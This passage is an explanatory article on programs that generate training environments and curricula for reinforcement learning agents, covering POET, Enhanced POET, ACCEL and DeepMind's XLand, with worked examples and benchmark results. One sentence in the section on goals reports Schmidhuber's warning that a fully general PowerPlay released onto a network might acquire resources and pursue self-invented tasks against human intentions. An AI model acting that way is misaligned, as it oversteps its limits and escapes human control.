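# Automatic generation of training environments and curricula, from POET to generative world models

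## What it means to generate training problems automatically

Automatic generation of training environments and curricula is a branch of machine learning in which a program creates or selects the problems that an AI system trains on. Usually, researchers pick a game, a set of labelled images or a robot task, and then look for an algorithm that does well on it. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, describe most of the field's history this way, from image recognition to Atari games and Go, and ask whether an algorithm could produce the problems while it solves them. One reason to want this, as Samvelyan (2024) argues in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, is that a system stops learning once it has learned what a fixed set of problems can teach, and it often does badly on anything that differs much from its training.

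Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behavior to raise the score.

### A walker on an obstacle course

In one standard test, a simulated two-legged robot has to cross a stretch of ground from left to right. According to the Farama Foundation's reference page, *Bipedal Walker*, the controller sets the motor speeds at two hips and two knees at each moment. It uses 24 readings, including the tilt and speed of the body, the positions of the joints, whether each leg touches the ground, and ten distance measurements from a simulated laser rangefinder. The controller is the *agent*, and its *policy* is the rule that turns readings into motor speeds. In the version that Wang and colleagues built, the policy is a small neural network, and training means adjusting its weights.

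The *reward* is the score for each step. Wang and colleagues compute it as 130 times the distance moved forward, minus 5 times the change in body tilt, minus a tiny penalty for motor effort. A fall subtracts 100 points. One attempt at the course is an *episode*, which ends when the walker falls, finishes or reaches 2,000 time steps. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode. Wang and colleagues use evolution strategies, a method in which they run 512 slightly altered copies of the network and shift its weights toward the copies that score better. They count a course as solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

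The *environment* is the simulated world and its rules, including gravity, the walker's body and the reward formula. A *level* is one particular course within it. Here a few numbers describe a level by setting the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of stairs, and the roughness of the ground, while a random seed fixes the exact layout. The *problem space* is everything those numbers can describe. Wang and colleagues call each course an environment, but many later authors call it a level, which distinguishes it from the world it belongs to.

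### Why a hard course defeats a beginner

Wang and colleagues took three difficult courses that their system had generated and solved, one with wide gaps, one with rugged hills and one with high stumps, and trained new agents on each from scratch. They made five attempts per course, each with up to 16,000 training steps, twice as many as in earlier work on the same walker. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The agents learned to walk up to a serious obstacle and stand there until time ran out. The same optimizer had produced successful agents for these courses when they trained on other courses first.

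Standing still makes sense under this reward formula. Suppose clearing a gap would earn 20 more points before the next gap. Since a fall loses 100, jumping raises the average score only if it succeeds more than five times in six. An agent that clears the gap one time in ten scores worse the more often it jumps, so training pushes it back towards waiting. Researchers call this a local optimum because every small change in behaviour lowers the score, although a large one would raise it a lot.

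Other obstacles to learning are less visible. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020) note in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* that an untrained agent, which starts with a random policy, can learn very slowly when opponents resist, when it represents its situation poorly, or when rewards are rare. For example, if a game gives a point only for winning, a beginner who never wins gets no reward to learn from.

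### Curricula, procedural generation and domain randomization

The oldest remedy is to teach easy things first. A *curriculum* is the changing sequence or mix of problems that a learner trains on. Narvekar and colleagues illustrate it with Quick Chess, a set of games for children that begins with only pawns on a five-by-five board, then adds the king, and works up to full chess. In machine learning the idea goes back at least to 1985, when a system learned to balance a pole on a moving cart by starting with long, light poles and moving to shorter, heavier ones (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020, *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL*). People designed most curricula for reinforcement learning by hand, one problem at a time, which only works if the designer knows which intermediate problems will help. Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone knows this for distant goals.

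*Procedural generation*, in which an algorithm builds levels from random seeds or parameters, addresses a different failure. An agent trained on a single level can end up fitted to that level alone. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that such policies do badly on slightly adjusted versions of the same level and often fail when only the random starting seed changes. The relevant test is therefore *zero-shot transfer*, meaning performance on unseen problems without further training. In the standard procedure for Procgen, a suite of generated video games, the agent trains on 200 levels and is then tested on the full range. Kirk and colleagues also point out that when an environment relies on seeds alone, a researcher cannot request the same level with wider gaps, so it is hard to find out exactly what the agent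 has failed to learn. They recommend combining random generation with features that people can control.

In *domain randomization*, the learner trains on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used it in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* to make a network trained only on simulated images work with a real camera. They gave the simulated objects random, unrealistic textures, reasoning that with enough variation the real world would look like another variant. The network located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to pick things up from a cluttered table. Such results take a good deal of human work. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers in practice first build a simulator close to the real system and calibrate it, so that the random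 variations will include the real system.

Domain randomization became the standard baseline, but it doesn't adapt to the learner's skill. A beginner gets the same mix of levels as an expert and spends much of its time falling over. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) measured how much this hurts performance. They trained five simulated four-legged robots with fourteen ways of choosing terrain, in 350 runs. Eight numbers set the slopes, stairs, bumps, trenches and blocks in each level. The table gives success rates for two of the robots, on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty and on structured terrain, such as regular staircases, that no method had trained on.

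| Training terrain | Go1, random | Go1, structured | Barkour, random | Barkour, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Random, at a tenth of full difficulty | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Hand-designed ladder of difficulty | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |

On random terrain, nearly all of the gain comes from making the training levels easy. The ladder, which robotics engineers already use, does better only on the unfamiliar terrain. Across all five robots and every type of test, the ladder statistically tied with the best method in 13 of 20 comparisons. The most successful automatic method did so in 11, and uniform randomization in none. The choice of method did not always matter much. On Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot, all fourteen methods finished within 3.8 percentage points of each other on random terrain. Still, as of October 2026,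 a simple hand-written rule is a serious competitor to systems that generate their own curricula.

### The loop

The ladder is a small version of the cycle that the automatic systems share. The program assigns a terrain to each group of 32 simulated robots, and the robots practise on it. If at least half of them succeed, the group moves to a harder version. If on average they cover less than half the commanded distance, it moves to an easier one. Then the cycle repeats. The ladder doesn't create new kinds of terrain, though. Each group keeps one terrain for the whole run, and only the difficulty changes.

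Automatic systems loosen that restriction, and many check proposed problems before training on them. These systems propose problems, filter them, train on the ones that pass, measure the result, and propose again. The part that proposes or selects problems is the *generator*, which many papers call the teacher, and the agent it trains is the *learner*, or student.

Somebody has to define the problem space before the loop can start. A generator that only sets eight terrain numbers can never produce a door, because those numbers cannot describe one.

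The builder then needs a source of proposals. Random draws and small random changes to existing levels take the least computation. Portelas and colleagues list several things an automatic curriculum can alter besides the terrain: the starting position (first near the goal, then farther away), the reward, the goal, or the opponent. Training an agent against copies of itself also counts, because each new opponent in effect changes the task. More recent systems get their problems from language models that write tasks or from neural networks that have learned to simulate a world.

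A filter keeps hopeless and trivial problems out of training, but it can be too strict or too loose. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, varied the condition that simulated organisms had to meet to reproduce. Evolution stagnated when the condition was extremely strict and when there was no condition.

The builder has to decide what carries over from one problem to the next during training. Narvekar and colleagues treat this transfer of knowledge as a separate component of curriculum learning, alongside creating tasks and ordering them. A system may train a single agent on all the problems, or keep many agents and copy a good agent between problems.

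Most of the methods differ in what they measure to select levels. Portelas and colleagues formulate the goal as finding a rule for selecting tasks that gives the best performance on a set of target tasks after some number of training steps. That performance is unknown during training, so every method optimizes a substitute. One is *learning progress*, the learner's latest score on a level minus its previous score there. Another is *learnability*, p × (1 − p), where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed. It peaks at 0.25 when the learner succeeds half the time and drops to about 0.05 at a success rate of 95 percent, so it favours levels that the learner solves sometimes but not reliably. A third is *regret*, the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the learner's score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats domain randomization as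 the special case in which the teacher assigns every level the same value and so draws at random.

The builder also needs a way to notice and fix a substitute that misleads or a generator that gets stuck on problems from which the agent learns nothing. The last decision is how to test the finished agent, and against which baselines. In the benchmark on four-legged robots by Gilewicz and colleagues, many of the automatic methods look far better compared with uniform randomization than with easy random levels.

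### Three precursors

*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011), which predates most systems that invent their own problems, combined inventing problems and learning to solve them in a single search. Its program looks for a new task and a modification of its own problem solver at the same time. It accepts a pair only after demonstrating that the old solver fails on the task, that the modified solver succeeds, and that the modified solver can still do everything it could do before. Because the program is free to pick a task with an easy solution, it can advance in short steps. Schmidhuber concedes that this search is greedy, and that a supply of easy tasks may for a time keep the program from learning hard ones.

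In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017) worked with a physical robot whose arm could reach two joysticks. One joystick steered a second robot that could push a ball, and the ball set off lights and sounds. The first robot set its own goals, such as moving an object to a certain position, and practised most in the families of goals where its competence was rising fastest. Here, *intrinsic motivation* means that the learner computes its own reward for choosing a goal from the progress it makes. Each attempt also helped with other goals, because a push that sent the ball the wrong way still taught the robot how to send it that way. The work contributed a practical rule for using learning progress to decide which self-made problem to practise next.

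Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, evolved a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that tried to solve them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. A single run with these criteria, and with no final objective or reward for novelty, produced increasingly complex mazes and networks that could solve them. Wang and colleagues point out that the method discards any maze that no current network can solve, even if one could learn to with a little practice. POET, which builds on this work, evaluates a new problem partly by whether its agents could learn to solve it.

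### Goals and human specification

One open question across this work is whether a program that makes its own problems is also setting its own goals. The walker's generator doesn't seem to be, because it changes only the terrain, while people chose to reward forward movement. The case of the robot with the joysticks is less clear, because in the framework of Forestier and colleagues, choosing a problem is the same as choosing a reward function. Schmidhuber ended his paper by warning against releasing a fully general version of PowerPlay onto a computer network, where it might acquire more resources, because its self-invented tasks could conflict with human intentions.

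Systems also differ in how much people still specify. For the walker, people wrote the physics, the body, the reward, the types of obstacle, the maximum size of each obstacle and the score that counts as success. Forestier and colleagues gave their robot no target, but they supplied the mathematical operators it used to build its goals, and it could not reach large parts of the resulting goal spaces.

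## A full run from start to finish: POET and Enhanced POET

POET is short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer. Each pair consists of an obstacle course and an agent, a neural network that trains on that course. A run starts with a single pair made up of flat ground and an agent with random weights. The program then repeats three operations. It makes new courses by altering existing ones, gives every agent one more training step on its own course, and periodically tests whether an agent from one course outscores the current agent on another.

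### One pass through the loop

Wang and colleagues use the numbers in this table to describe a course. The program draws the size of each stump, gap and step from the range for that type of obstacle. It also stores the random seed so that it can rebuild the course exactly.

| Parameter | First value | Change per mutation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Gap width | 0.0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
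| Step height | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness | random, up to 0.6 | random, up to 0.6 | 10.0 |

Suppose a course has stumps up to 0.4 high and a roughness of 0.3, and its agent scores 240. A course may reproduce once its agent scores at least 200, so this one qualifies. The program picks a parent at random from all the qualifying courses, copies it, shifts some or all of its parameters by one mutation step, and gives the copy a new seed. It repeats this until it has 512 children.

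Most of the new courses will never enter training. Each one starts with a copy of its parent's agent, which the program runs on the new course. The program admits the course only if the agent scores between 50 and 300. A score of 30 means the course is too hard, and 310 means it is too easy. This rule is POET's *minimal criterion*. Unlike Brant and Stanley's rule for mazes, it admits courses that no agent can finish yet. It also admits some courses that need no learning, since a walker that reaches the far end with 240 points has already passed the mark of 230 for solving the course.

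The program then ranks the survivors by novelty. A child's novelty is the average distance between its list of numbers and the five most similar lists among all courses that are active now or were active earlier. If those five distances are 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, the novelty is 0.6, and a child with a novelty of 1.1 goes ahead of it. Counting the retired courses keeps the program from returning to problems it has already used. As written, the formula treats one mutation of gap width as twice as big a change as one mutation of stump height, whichever of the two makes more difference to a walker. (The paper's main text gives priority to the lowest-scoring children instead, but its pseudocode ranks them by novelty, as do Wang, Stanley and Clune (2019) in *POET*, a blog post on the project.)

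Before adding a child course, the program tries every other agent on it, keeps the best one, and checks its score against the band again, because a course that was hard for its parent's agent may be trivial for another. At most 20 courses stay active. When a new one exceeds that limit, the program removes the oldest, whether or not its agent has solved it.

Every active agent then takes one step of evolution strategies on its own course. The program draws 512 random changes ε to the network's weights θ, scales them by a number σ, runs each altered network on the course, and records its score E. The new weights are

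θ + α × (1 / 512σ) × Σ Eε,

so the changes that went with high scores count for more. To reduce noise, the program first replaces the raw scores with their ranks. The step size α starts at 0.01 and shrinks to 0.001, while σ shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01. Both return to their starting values whenever a new agent takes over a course.

### Moving agents between courses

For transfers, the program takes each course in turn and tests all the other agents on it, both as they are and after a single training step on that course. If the best of these candidates beats the course's current agent, a copy of the candidate replaces it. With 20 courses, the program tests 19 agents on each, so a full round needs 380 extra training steps, compared with 20 in an ordinary iteration.

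The blog post describes one exchange in detail. On flat ground, an agent learned to shuffle forward on bent knees, and by iteration 400 it scored 298. POET then generated a child course with small stumps, where a copy of the agent kept stumbling and scored 207. Several hundred iterations later, the copy had learned to stand up and jump, and at iteration 1,175 it scored 304 on the stumps. POET then tested it on the original flat course, where it scored 311, replaced the kneeling agent, and went on to reach 349. Wang and colleagues also trained the kneeling agent on flat ground for 3,000 iterations without transfer, and its score never passed 309. Practice on a harder course had produced a better solution to the easier one, and a curriculum that only moves from easy to hard would have missed it.

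In each of three long runs, POET made about 19,000 replacement attempts, each of which tested all the outside agents on a single course. Between 49 and 54 percent of the attempts replaced the course's agent. A high replacement rate doesn't prove that transfer is useful, so Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times without transfer.

To compare the runs, Wang and colleagues graded courses by three conditions: stumps up to at least 2.4 high, gaps up to at least 6 wide, and roughness of at least 4.5. These are 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in the standard hard version of the walker. A course that meets one condition is "challenging", one that meets two is "very challenging", and one that meets all three is "extremely challenging". Without transfer, no run solved an extremely challenging course. The researchers also drew 3,000 courses at random, a thousand from each grade, and measured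 how far each lay from the nearest course that a run had created and solved. The courses solved with transfer lay significantly closer to the random ones. There were only three runs with transfer and three without, but this is the most convincing of the POET experiments because the 3,000 courses were drawn at random rather than taken from POET's own record.

In *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (2022), Dharna, Hoover and colleagues studied which transfers matter. Using PINSKY, a POET-style system for two-dimensional video games, they grouped the levels of a dungeon game into families and traced how agents moved among them. Transfers between families were rare, but the system's success depended on them.

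### Comparisons with other ways of training

Direct training failed on a staircase with oversized steps and on a mixture of gaps and stumps, with best scores of 24.0 and 19.2, as it had on the earlier courses with gaps, hills and stumps. Training from scratch on a hard course is a weak baseline, so Wang and colleagues also built a curriculum for each target.

This *direct-path* curriculum starts on flat ground. Whenever the agent reaches 200 points, each obstacle setting either stays the same or rises by one mutation step, with equal probability, until it reaches the target's value. The agent gets as many training steps as POET spent on the line of courses that led to the target.

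The targets came from the three long runs, which lasted up to 25,200 iterations and took about ten days each on 256 processor cores. After creating a course, POET needed on average 638 iterations to solve it if it was challenging, 1,180 if it was very challenging and 2,178 if it was extremely challenging. Wang and colleagues sampled six solved courses from each run, two of each grade, and gave the curriculum five attempts at each. The curriculum often solved the challenging courses but failed on the two higher grades, and it ended further from the target the harder the target was.

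All 18 targets were courses that POET had already solved. The experiment therefore shows that POET can solve some courses that this curriculum can't, but not that POET would win on courses that someone else had picked. A run tries many courses and retires some before its agents solve them, so the solved ones are partly those on which POET got lucky, and POET never had to attempt a course that the curriculum had reached first. A fairer test would give both methods a list of courses fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues concede that POET can't guarantee reaching any particular target, and that some analysis after the fact is often necessary when an algorithm has no preset goal. The statistical tests on direct training are also weak, because they compare five control runs with a single POET score for each course, which is valid only if that score is typical of POET.

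### The minimal criterion in other worlds

The limits of 50 and 300 suit a walker that earns points for every bit of forward movement. In *Watts*, Dharna, Summers and colleagues (2022) rebuilt POET from interchangeable parts and found that such limits can fail even in the walker's own environment. An agent with no randomness in its actions soon scored above the upper limit on flat ground but struggled to reach the lower limit on more complicated courses, so the program stopped adding difficult ones. Adding randomness to the agent's actions restored the usual behaviour.

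The problem was worse in a maze. An agent that reached the goal scored 1 minus the fraction of 500 time steps it had used, and Dharna and colleagues set the limits at 0.1 and 0.9. An agent had to reach the goal within 450 steps to score 0.1, so the lower limit required it to solve the new maze already. POET was supposed to remove that restriction. Over 10,000 passes through the loop, only one reproduction attempt in 800 succeeded, and the program rejected nearly all the others as too hard.

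PINSKY uses a different filter for this reason. It rejects a level as too easy if a randomly moving agent can win, and as too hard if a planning program that simulates possible moves can't. This works for games with sparse rewards, but it needs a simulator fast enough for planning.

### Enhanced POET: novelty from rankings

POET's novelty measure only works if people have already listed the features of a course, such as the height of its stumps. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with a measure that depends only on how agents perform. According to Uber's accompanying blog post, also titled *Enhanced POET* (2020), a course that ranks the agents in an order no earlier course has produced probably poses a new kind of challenge. For example, an agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but it may come first among high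 stumps.

To compute the measure, the program runs every current and archived agent on the course, clips very low and very high scores, ranks the agents, and spreads the ranks evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. Without clipping, a ranking of agents that all fail outright would be mostly noise. Here is an invented example with five agents and clipping limits of 50 and 300, in which agent E walks with one leg raised.

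| Agent | Score on flat ground | Scaled rank | Score among stumps | Scaled rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 320, clipped to 300 | 0.50 | 120 | 0.00 |
| B | 290 | 0.25 | 90 | −0.25 |
| C | 250 | 0.00 | 160 | 0.25 |
| D | 180 | −0.25 | 20, clipped to 50 | −0.50 |
| E | 150 | −0.50 | 220 | 0.50 |

The distance between two courses is the straight-line distance between their columns of ranks. Here the ranks differ by 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 1.625, so the distance is about 1.27. Completely reversing the order would give about 1.58, the most possible with five agents. A harder course that lowered every flat-ground score by 20 without changing the order would be at distance 0 from flat ground, so it would add no novelty. As before, a course's novelty is its average distance to its five nearest neighbours.

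Wang and colleagues first tried the new measure on the old kind of course, where it produced the same variety and difficulty as the original measure but needed 82 percent more training steps. The extra training seems reasonable, since they had designed the original measure for those courses and the new one can work in almost any environment. But the new measure can only register differences that the current agents reveal, so an unfamiliar obstacle that hinders all of them equally would not count as new.

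### A stricter transfer test and freer terrain

Wang and colleagues suspected that many of POET's successful transfers were false positives. Scores vary by chance, and a visiting agent could displace the resident with a single good score, either before or after an extra training step. In Enhanced POET, a visitor has to beat the best of the resident's five most recent scores both before and after the training step. Suppose the resident's last five scores are 231, 240, 228, 236 and 233. A visitor that scores 238 before the training step fails, and the program saves computation by skipping that step. In the original POET, the visitor would have beaten the resident's latest score of 233.

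With this rule, the share of successful replacements fell from 50 to 22 percent, and POET reached the same variety and difficulty with about 80 percent of the computation. A version that skipped the training step for visitors did poorly. Most of the transfers that still succeeded were between similar courses, and a few were between distant ones, much as in PINSKY.

The new measure of novelty also made it possible to change how the terrain is generated. In the original system, mutations could produce only stumps, gaps, steps and roughness. Enhanced POET describes each course with a small neural network, separate from the agent's. This *compositional pattern-producing network* takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there, and the program computes the height at every position to draw the landscape. The first networks have no hidden units, so the ground is usually flat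 or sloping. Later mutations add detail by changing the weights or adding units and connections. In theory, a large enough network can describe arbitrarily detailed ground. But it returns only one height for each position, so it can't describe a tunnel or an overhang. The walker's body and hand-written reward stay the same.

### Courses solved by specialists

A full run of Enhanced POET lasted 60,000 iterations with 40 active courses, and took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The program attempted transfers every 25 iterations and tried to create new courses every 150. Wang and colleagues then ran the same kind of comparison as before, but chose the target courses more systematically. From each of five runs, they took the course with the lowest initial score among those POET had solved in the first tenth of the run, and did the same for the middle of the run and for the last tenth.

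The researchers trained new agents on these 15 targets with evolution strategies and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Some agents trained directly on the target, and others followed a curriculum that raised the terrain from flat to full height in 50 equal steps. Each combination of algorithm and training method got five runs per target, for 300 in all. The agents could solve early targets but did significantly worse than POET on the late ones, and direct training solved none of those. Since PPO failed too, the earlier result wasn't specific to evolution strategies. But all 15 targets were again courses that POET had solved. The new agents' computing budget was based on the computation POET used on each target and its ancestors, including attempts to transfer agents into them, but excluded the training that transferred agents had done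 on other courses.

The agents that solved these courses were specialists. Wang and colleagues tested the agents from the first 80 courses of one run on all 80, and none could handle most of them. Each agent solved its own course, but most did badly on courses created much later, and they had only limited success on earlier, often easier ones.

In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues introduced ACCEL, which mutates courses as POET does but trains a single agent on all of them. That agent solved 12 percent of 1,000 newly generated, extremely challenging courses. They also recreated six extremely challenging settings from POET's published plots. Nine of ten ACCEL runs solved at least one of the six at least once in 100 attempts, though the success rate was low. The comparison favours POET, because a POET agent trains on one fixed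 layout while ACCEL's agent faced a new layout each time. They didn't run POET on the 1,000 new courses, so the paper doesn't show how its specialists would have done there.

ACCEL used less than 0.5 percent of POET's simulation steps (the paper's introduction has 0.05 percent) and a single graphics processor. In *TRACED* (2025), which still uses the walker as a test, ACCEL needs about 33 hours for 10,000 training updates. POET is a poor choice for someone who wants one robust walker. The reason to use it is that specialists may be able to solve courses that no generalist can, which Parker-Holder and colleagues also think likely, though the specialists may overfit.

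### Counting new courses that agents solve

A system with no final goal has no final score, so Wang and colleagues proposed tracking the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS). A course counts if it is neither too hard nor too easy when the program checks it against every agent from the run so far, including archived ones, and if an agent eventually solves it.

In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, it kept rising almost in a straight line, slowing slightly after 30,000. Each curve is the median of five runs. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the old encoding, which gradually ran out of new courses. That is plausible, but the two systems also differ in their novelty measure and transfer test, so the comparison can't separate the causes. The researchers attribute the later slowdown to harder courses,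 on which agents take longer to reach the score required for reproduction. They also expect the count to flatten eventually, because this walker can physically cross only so many landscapes.

Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning*, suspected the agents instead. They reran Enhanced POET with 20 active courses, and growth in the count slowed after about 13,000 iterations. A version with smaller agent networks did much worse. When they let the agents' networks change structure during training, the best version's count kept growing steadily. They conclude that a network of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity. The evidence for this is mixed, because the best version generally used fewer units than the fixed networks, so size alone can't explain its advantage, and it also used a different training algorithm. Each run took 50,000 to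 200,000 processor hours, so they ran each method only twice.

The count is also limited because neither of its two conditions requires a new course to be interesting. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) adds that condition, with a language model as the judge. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) raises a deeper objection. A system that never leaves mazes could keep producing variations that its agent first struggles with and then solves. The count would keep rising, even though the agent could still only solve mazes.

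## Defining the space of possible problems: parameters, rules and XLand

The designers of a problem generator first have to choose an *encoding*, the format for representing problems. The encoding limits which problems the generator can ever produce, and Wang and colleagues blamed the original POET's encoding when the system ran short of new courses.

### Parameters, grids and grammars

The simplest encoding is a short list of numbers, like POET's terrain settings. Designers can build one quickly, and a small change to a number usually gives a similar course. But every new kind of obstacle needs a new setting and new code. Enhanced POET replaced the list with networks that generate the terrain, but these could still describe only the height of the ground.

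A grid editor lets the generator build levels by placing a few types of item on a board of squares. In Minigrid, a family of small grid worlds, these include doors, keys, balls and coloured squares. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the generator can add or remove a room, move the agent, or add, move and replace objects. Nobody has to list the layouts in advance, and there can be a huge number of them. A 13-by-13 board where each square is either wall or floor has 2^169 layouts, or about 7 × 10^50. Most are useless because about half their squares are walls, which usually leaves no route between distant points. The rest are all mazes, so the agent has the same task in every one despite the huge number of layouts.

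A grammar consists of a vocabulary and rules for combining it, both written by the designers. Samvelyan describes MiniHack, a toolkit built on the dungeon game NetHack, in which a short text file defines a whole family of levels. One file picks lava, water or ice at random, draws two rivers of it, adds two random monsters, turns 5 percent of the floor into trees and places a staircase. Another part of the toolkit sets the rewards. Designers can use NetHack's many creatures and terrains without programming them, but a level can't contain anything that NetHack lacks.

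Designers can go further and let a language model write environments as code, or train a neural network to act as the simulator. They then lose guarantees that a hand-built space offers, such as physics that works the same way in every task.

### How XLand builds a task

XLand, a 3D game world from the AI company DeepMind, is the largest attempt to combine worlds, goals and other players in one hand-built space. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a world, a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players, called co-players.

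In XLand, the world is the complete starting state. A program lays floor tiles and ramps on a grid so that neighbouring pieces fit together, and keeps the largest connected area for play. It then places cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours, and up to three players. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object for five seconds, and the other removes an object or player for three seconds.

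Goals are built from four relations: *near* (within one metre), *see*, *hold* and *on* (touching a floor of a certain colour). Applying these to the players, nine kinds of object and five floor colours gives 212 basic statements, such as "the black cube is on the blue floor". A goal can combine statements using "and", "or" and "not". Each player sees its own goal but not the others', and views the world through a first-person camera. An episode lasts 900 time steps, or two minutes, and a player earns one point for every step on which its goal is satisfied.

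Here is one complete task, which Stooke and colleagues used to study conflict between players.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| World | A fixed landscape with a purple sphere and a yellow sphere, equally far from where the agent starts. The orange and grey floors are in view from the beginning. |
| Agent's goal | on(purple sphere, orange floor) **or** on(yellow sphere, orange floor) |
| Co-player's goal | on(yellow sphere, grey floor) |
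| Co-player's policy | A copy of the agent saved at some point in training |

An agent that gets the purple sphere onto the orange floor at step 200 and leaves it there earns about 700 points. It could use the yellow sphere instead, but the co-player needs that one. The choice wouldn't matter if the co-player never moved, so changing only the co-player changes the problem. Stooke and colleagues matched 13 saved copies of the agent, which had never trained against each other, for 1,000 episodes per pair. Copies with more training chose the sphere that avoided a conflict more often, but this didn't reliably raise their scores.

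The designers also need to control what kind of games the program produces, including how competitive they are. Among the outcomes that reward at least one player, competitiveness is the fraction that reward exactly one. The three statements in this task can be true or false in eight combinations. If all eight are possible, seven reward at least one player and four of those reward exactly one, so the competitiveness is 4/7. A game in which both players have the same goal scores 0, and hide and seek scores 1. Random sampling almost never produces a fully competitive game, so the program starts from a random game and edits its goals step by step towards a target value.

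By a conservative estimate, a grid of 9 by 9 tiles allows more than 10^16 landscapes, and goals with three options of three statements each allow more than 10^37 two-player games. There are far fewer games than maze board layouts, but the games differ in what the player has to do.

### Choosing tasks and training in generations

Most XLand tasks are too easy or too hard for a given agent. The program therefore draws candidate tasks and runs ten episodes of each with the current agent and ten with a player that moves at random. It trains the agent on a candidate only if the task passes three tests. Stooke and colleagues give the thresholds below as examples.

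| Test | Example threshold | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't already do very well | No score above 450 in ten episodes | Tasks the agent has nearly mastered |
| The agent beats random movement | Ahead by more than 2 points in all ten | Tasks that are too hard for now |
| Random movement does badly | Average below 5 points | Tasks that need no skill |

A task would pass if the agent scores between 20 and 300 on it and the random player scores 0, but would fail once the agent reaches 500. This resembles POET's minimal criterion, except that the thresholds change during training. Stooke and colleagues trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds. When one agent clearly outperformed another, a copy of it replaced the weaker one, and the program randomly adjusted the copy's thresholds.

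Agents were hard to compare because the highest possible score differs from task to task. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided each score by the best result that a mixture of known agents could achieve on the same game. They compared agents at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of these scores. An agent could win a comparison only if it was at least as good at all three, so excelling at half the games and failing the rest was not enough.

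Under the second test, an agent that never scores has nothing to train on because it can't beat random movement, much as POET stalled in a maze where agents scored only by reaching the goal. To get agents started, Stooke and colleagues changed the reward for the first two generations. The agent earned a point for satisfying its goal, then for undoing it, then for satisfying it again, which encouraged it to move things around. The next three generations trained on the ordinary reward. For its first 4 billion steps, each new generation learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one, which also joined the pool of co-players.

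After two generations, the best agent scored at least one point on 91 percent of the test tasks, but its 10th-percentile score was only 23 percent of the reference level. By the fifth generation, the best agent scored on 95 percent of the tasks. The other 5 percent were tasks that a human couldn't solve either, such as making an unwilling opponent pick something up. Its 10th-percentile score was 82 percent of the reference level, and its median score was 112 percent. Scores can exceed 100 percent because the reference comes from a fixed set of earlier agents. According to DeepMind's blog post *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, with about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds.

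When Stooke and colleagues trained agents without the three tests for choosing tasks and left everything else unchanged, the 10th-percentile score was about 65 percent lower. Fixing the thresholds and other training settings instead of adjusting them lowered it by about 20 percent.

### Games the agent had not trained on

The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training. The final agent earned some reward on 36 of them, including hide and seek in both roles, capture the flag and king of the hill. As the hider, it ran from the seeker and often went up a ramp to the far side of a platform, which forced the seeker to go around.

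Earning some reward is a low bar, since a single point counts. On a selection of the hand-written tasks, the agent averaged 39 percent of the 900-point maximum without further training. After 100 million more steps on each task, which took about half an hour, it reached 77 percent. Agents trained from scratch for the same half hour reached 9 percent, and most of them scored nothing. The broad training clearly helped, even on tasks the agent didn't play well at first.

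Hide and seek was also less new to the agent than it sounds, because it combines familiar parts. The agent never trained on the game itself, but it did train on games in which it had to see another player who had some other goal.

The agent failed at tasks with unfamiliar elements. The training worlds had no areas that a player could enter but not leave, and in a hand-written task with a chasm between the agent and its target, agents fell in and could not get out. They also failed a task in which the agent has to lead a co-player that follows it to a certain floor. The co-player's goal is hidden, so the agent has to notice how it behaves. Half an hour of practice on an easier version was enough for the agent to learn this, so it had lacked relevant experience rather than ability. Stooke and colleagues say that the agent's network and the space of environments limit how far the training process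 can go.

### Changing the rules: Adaptive Agent

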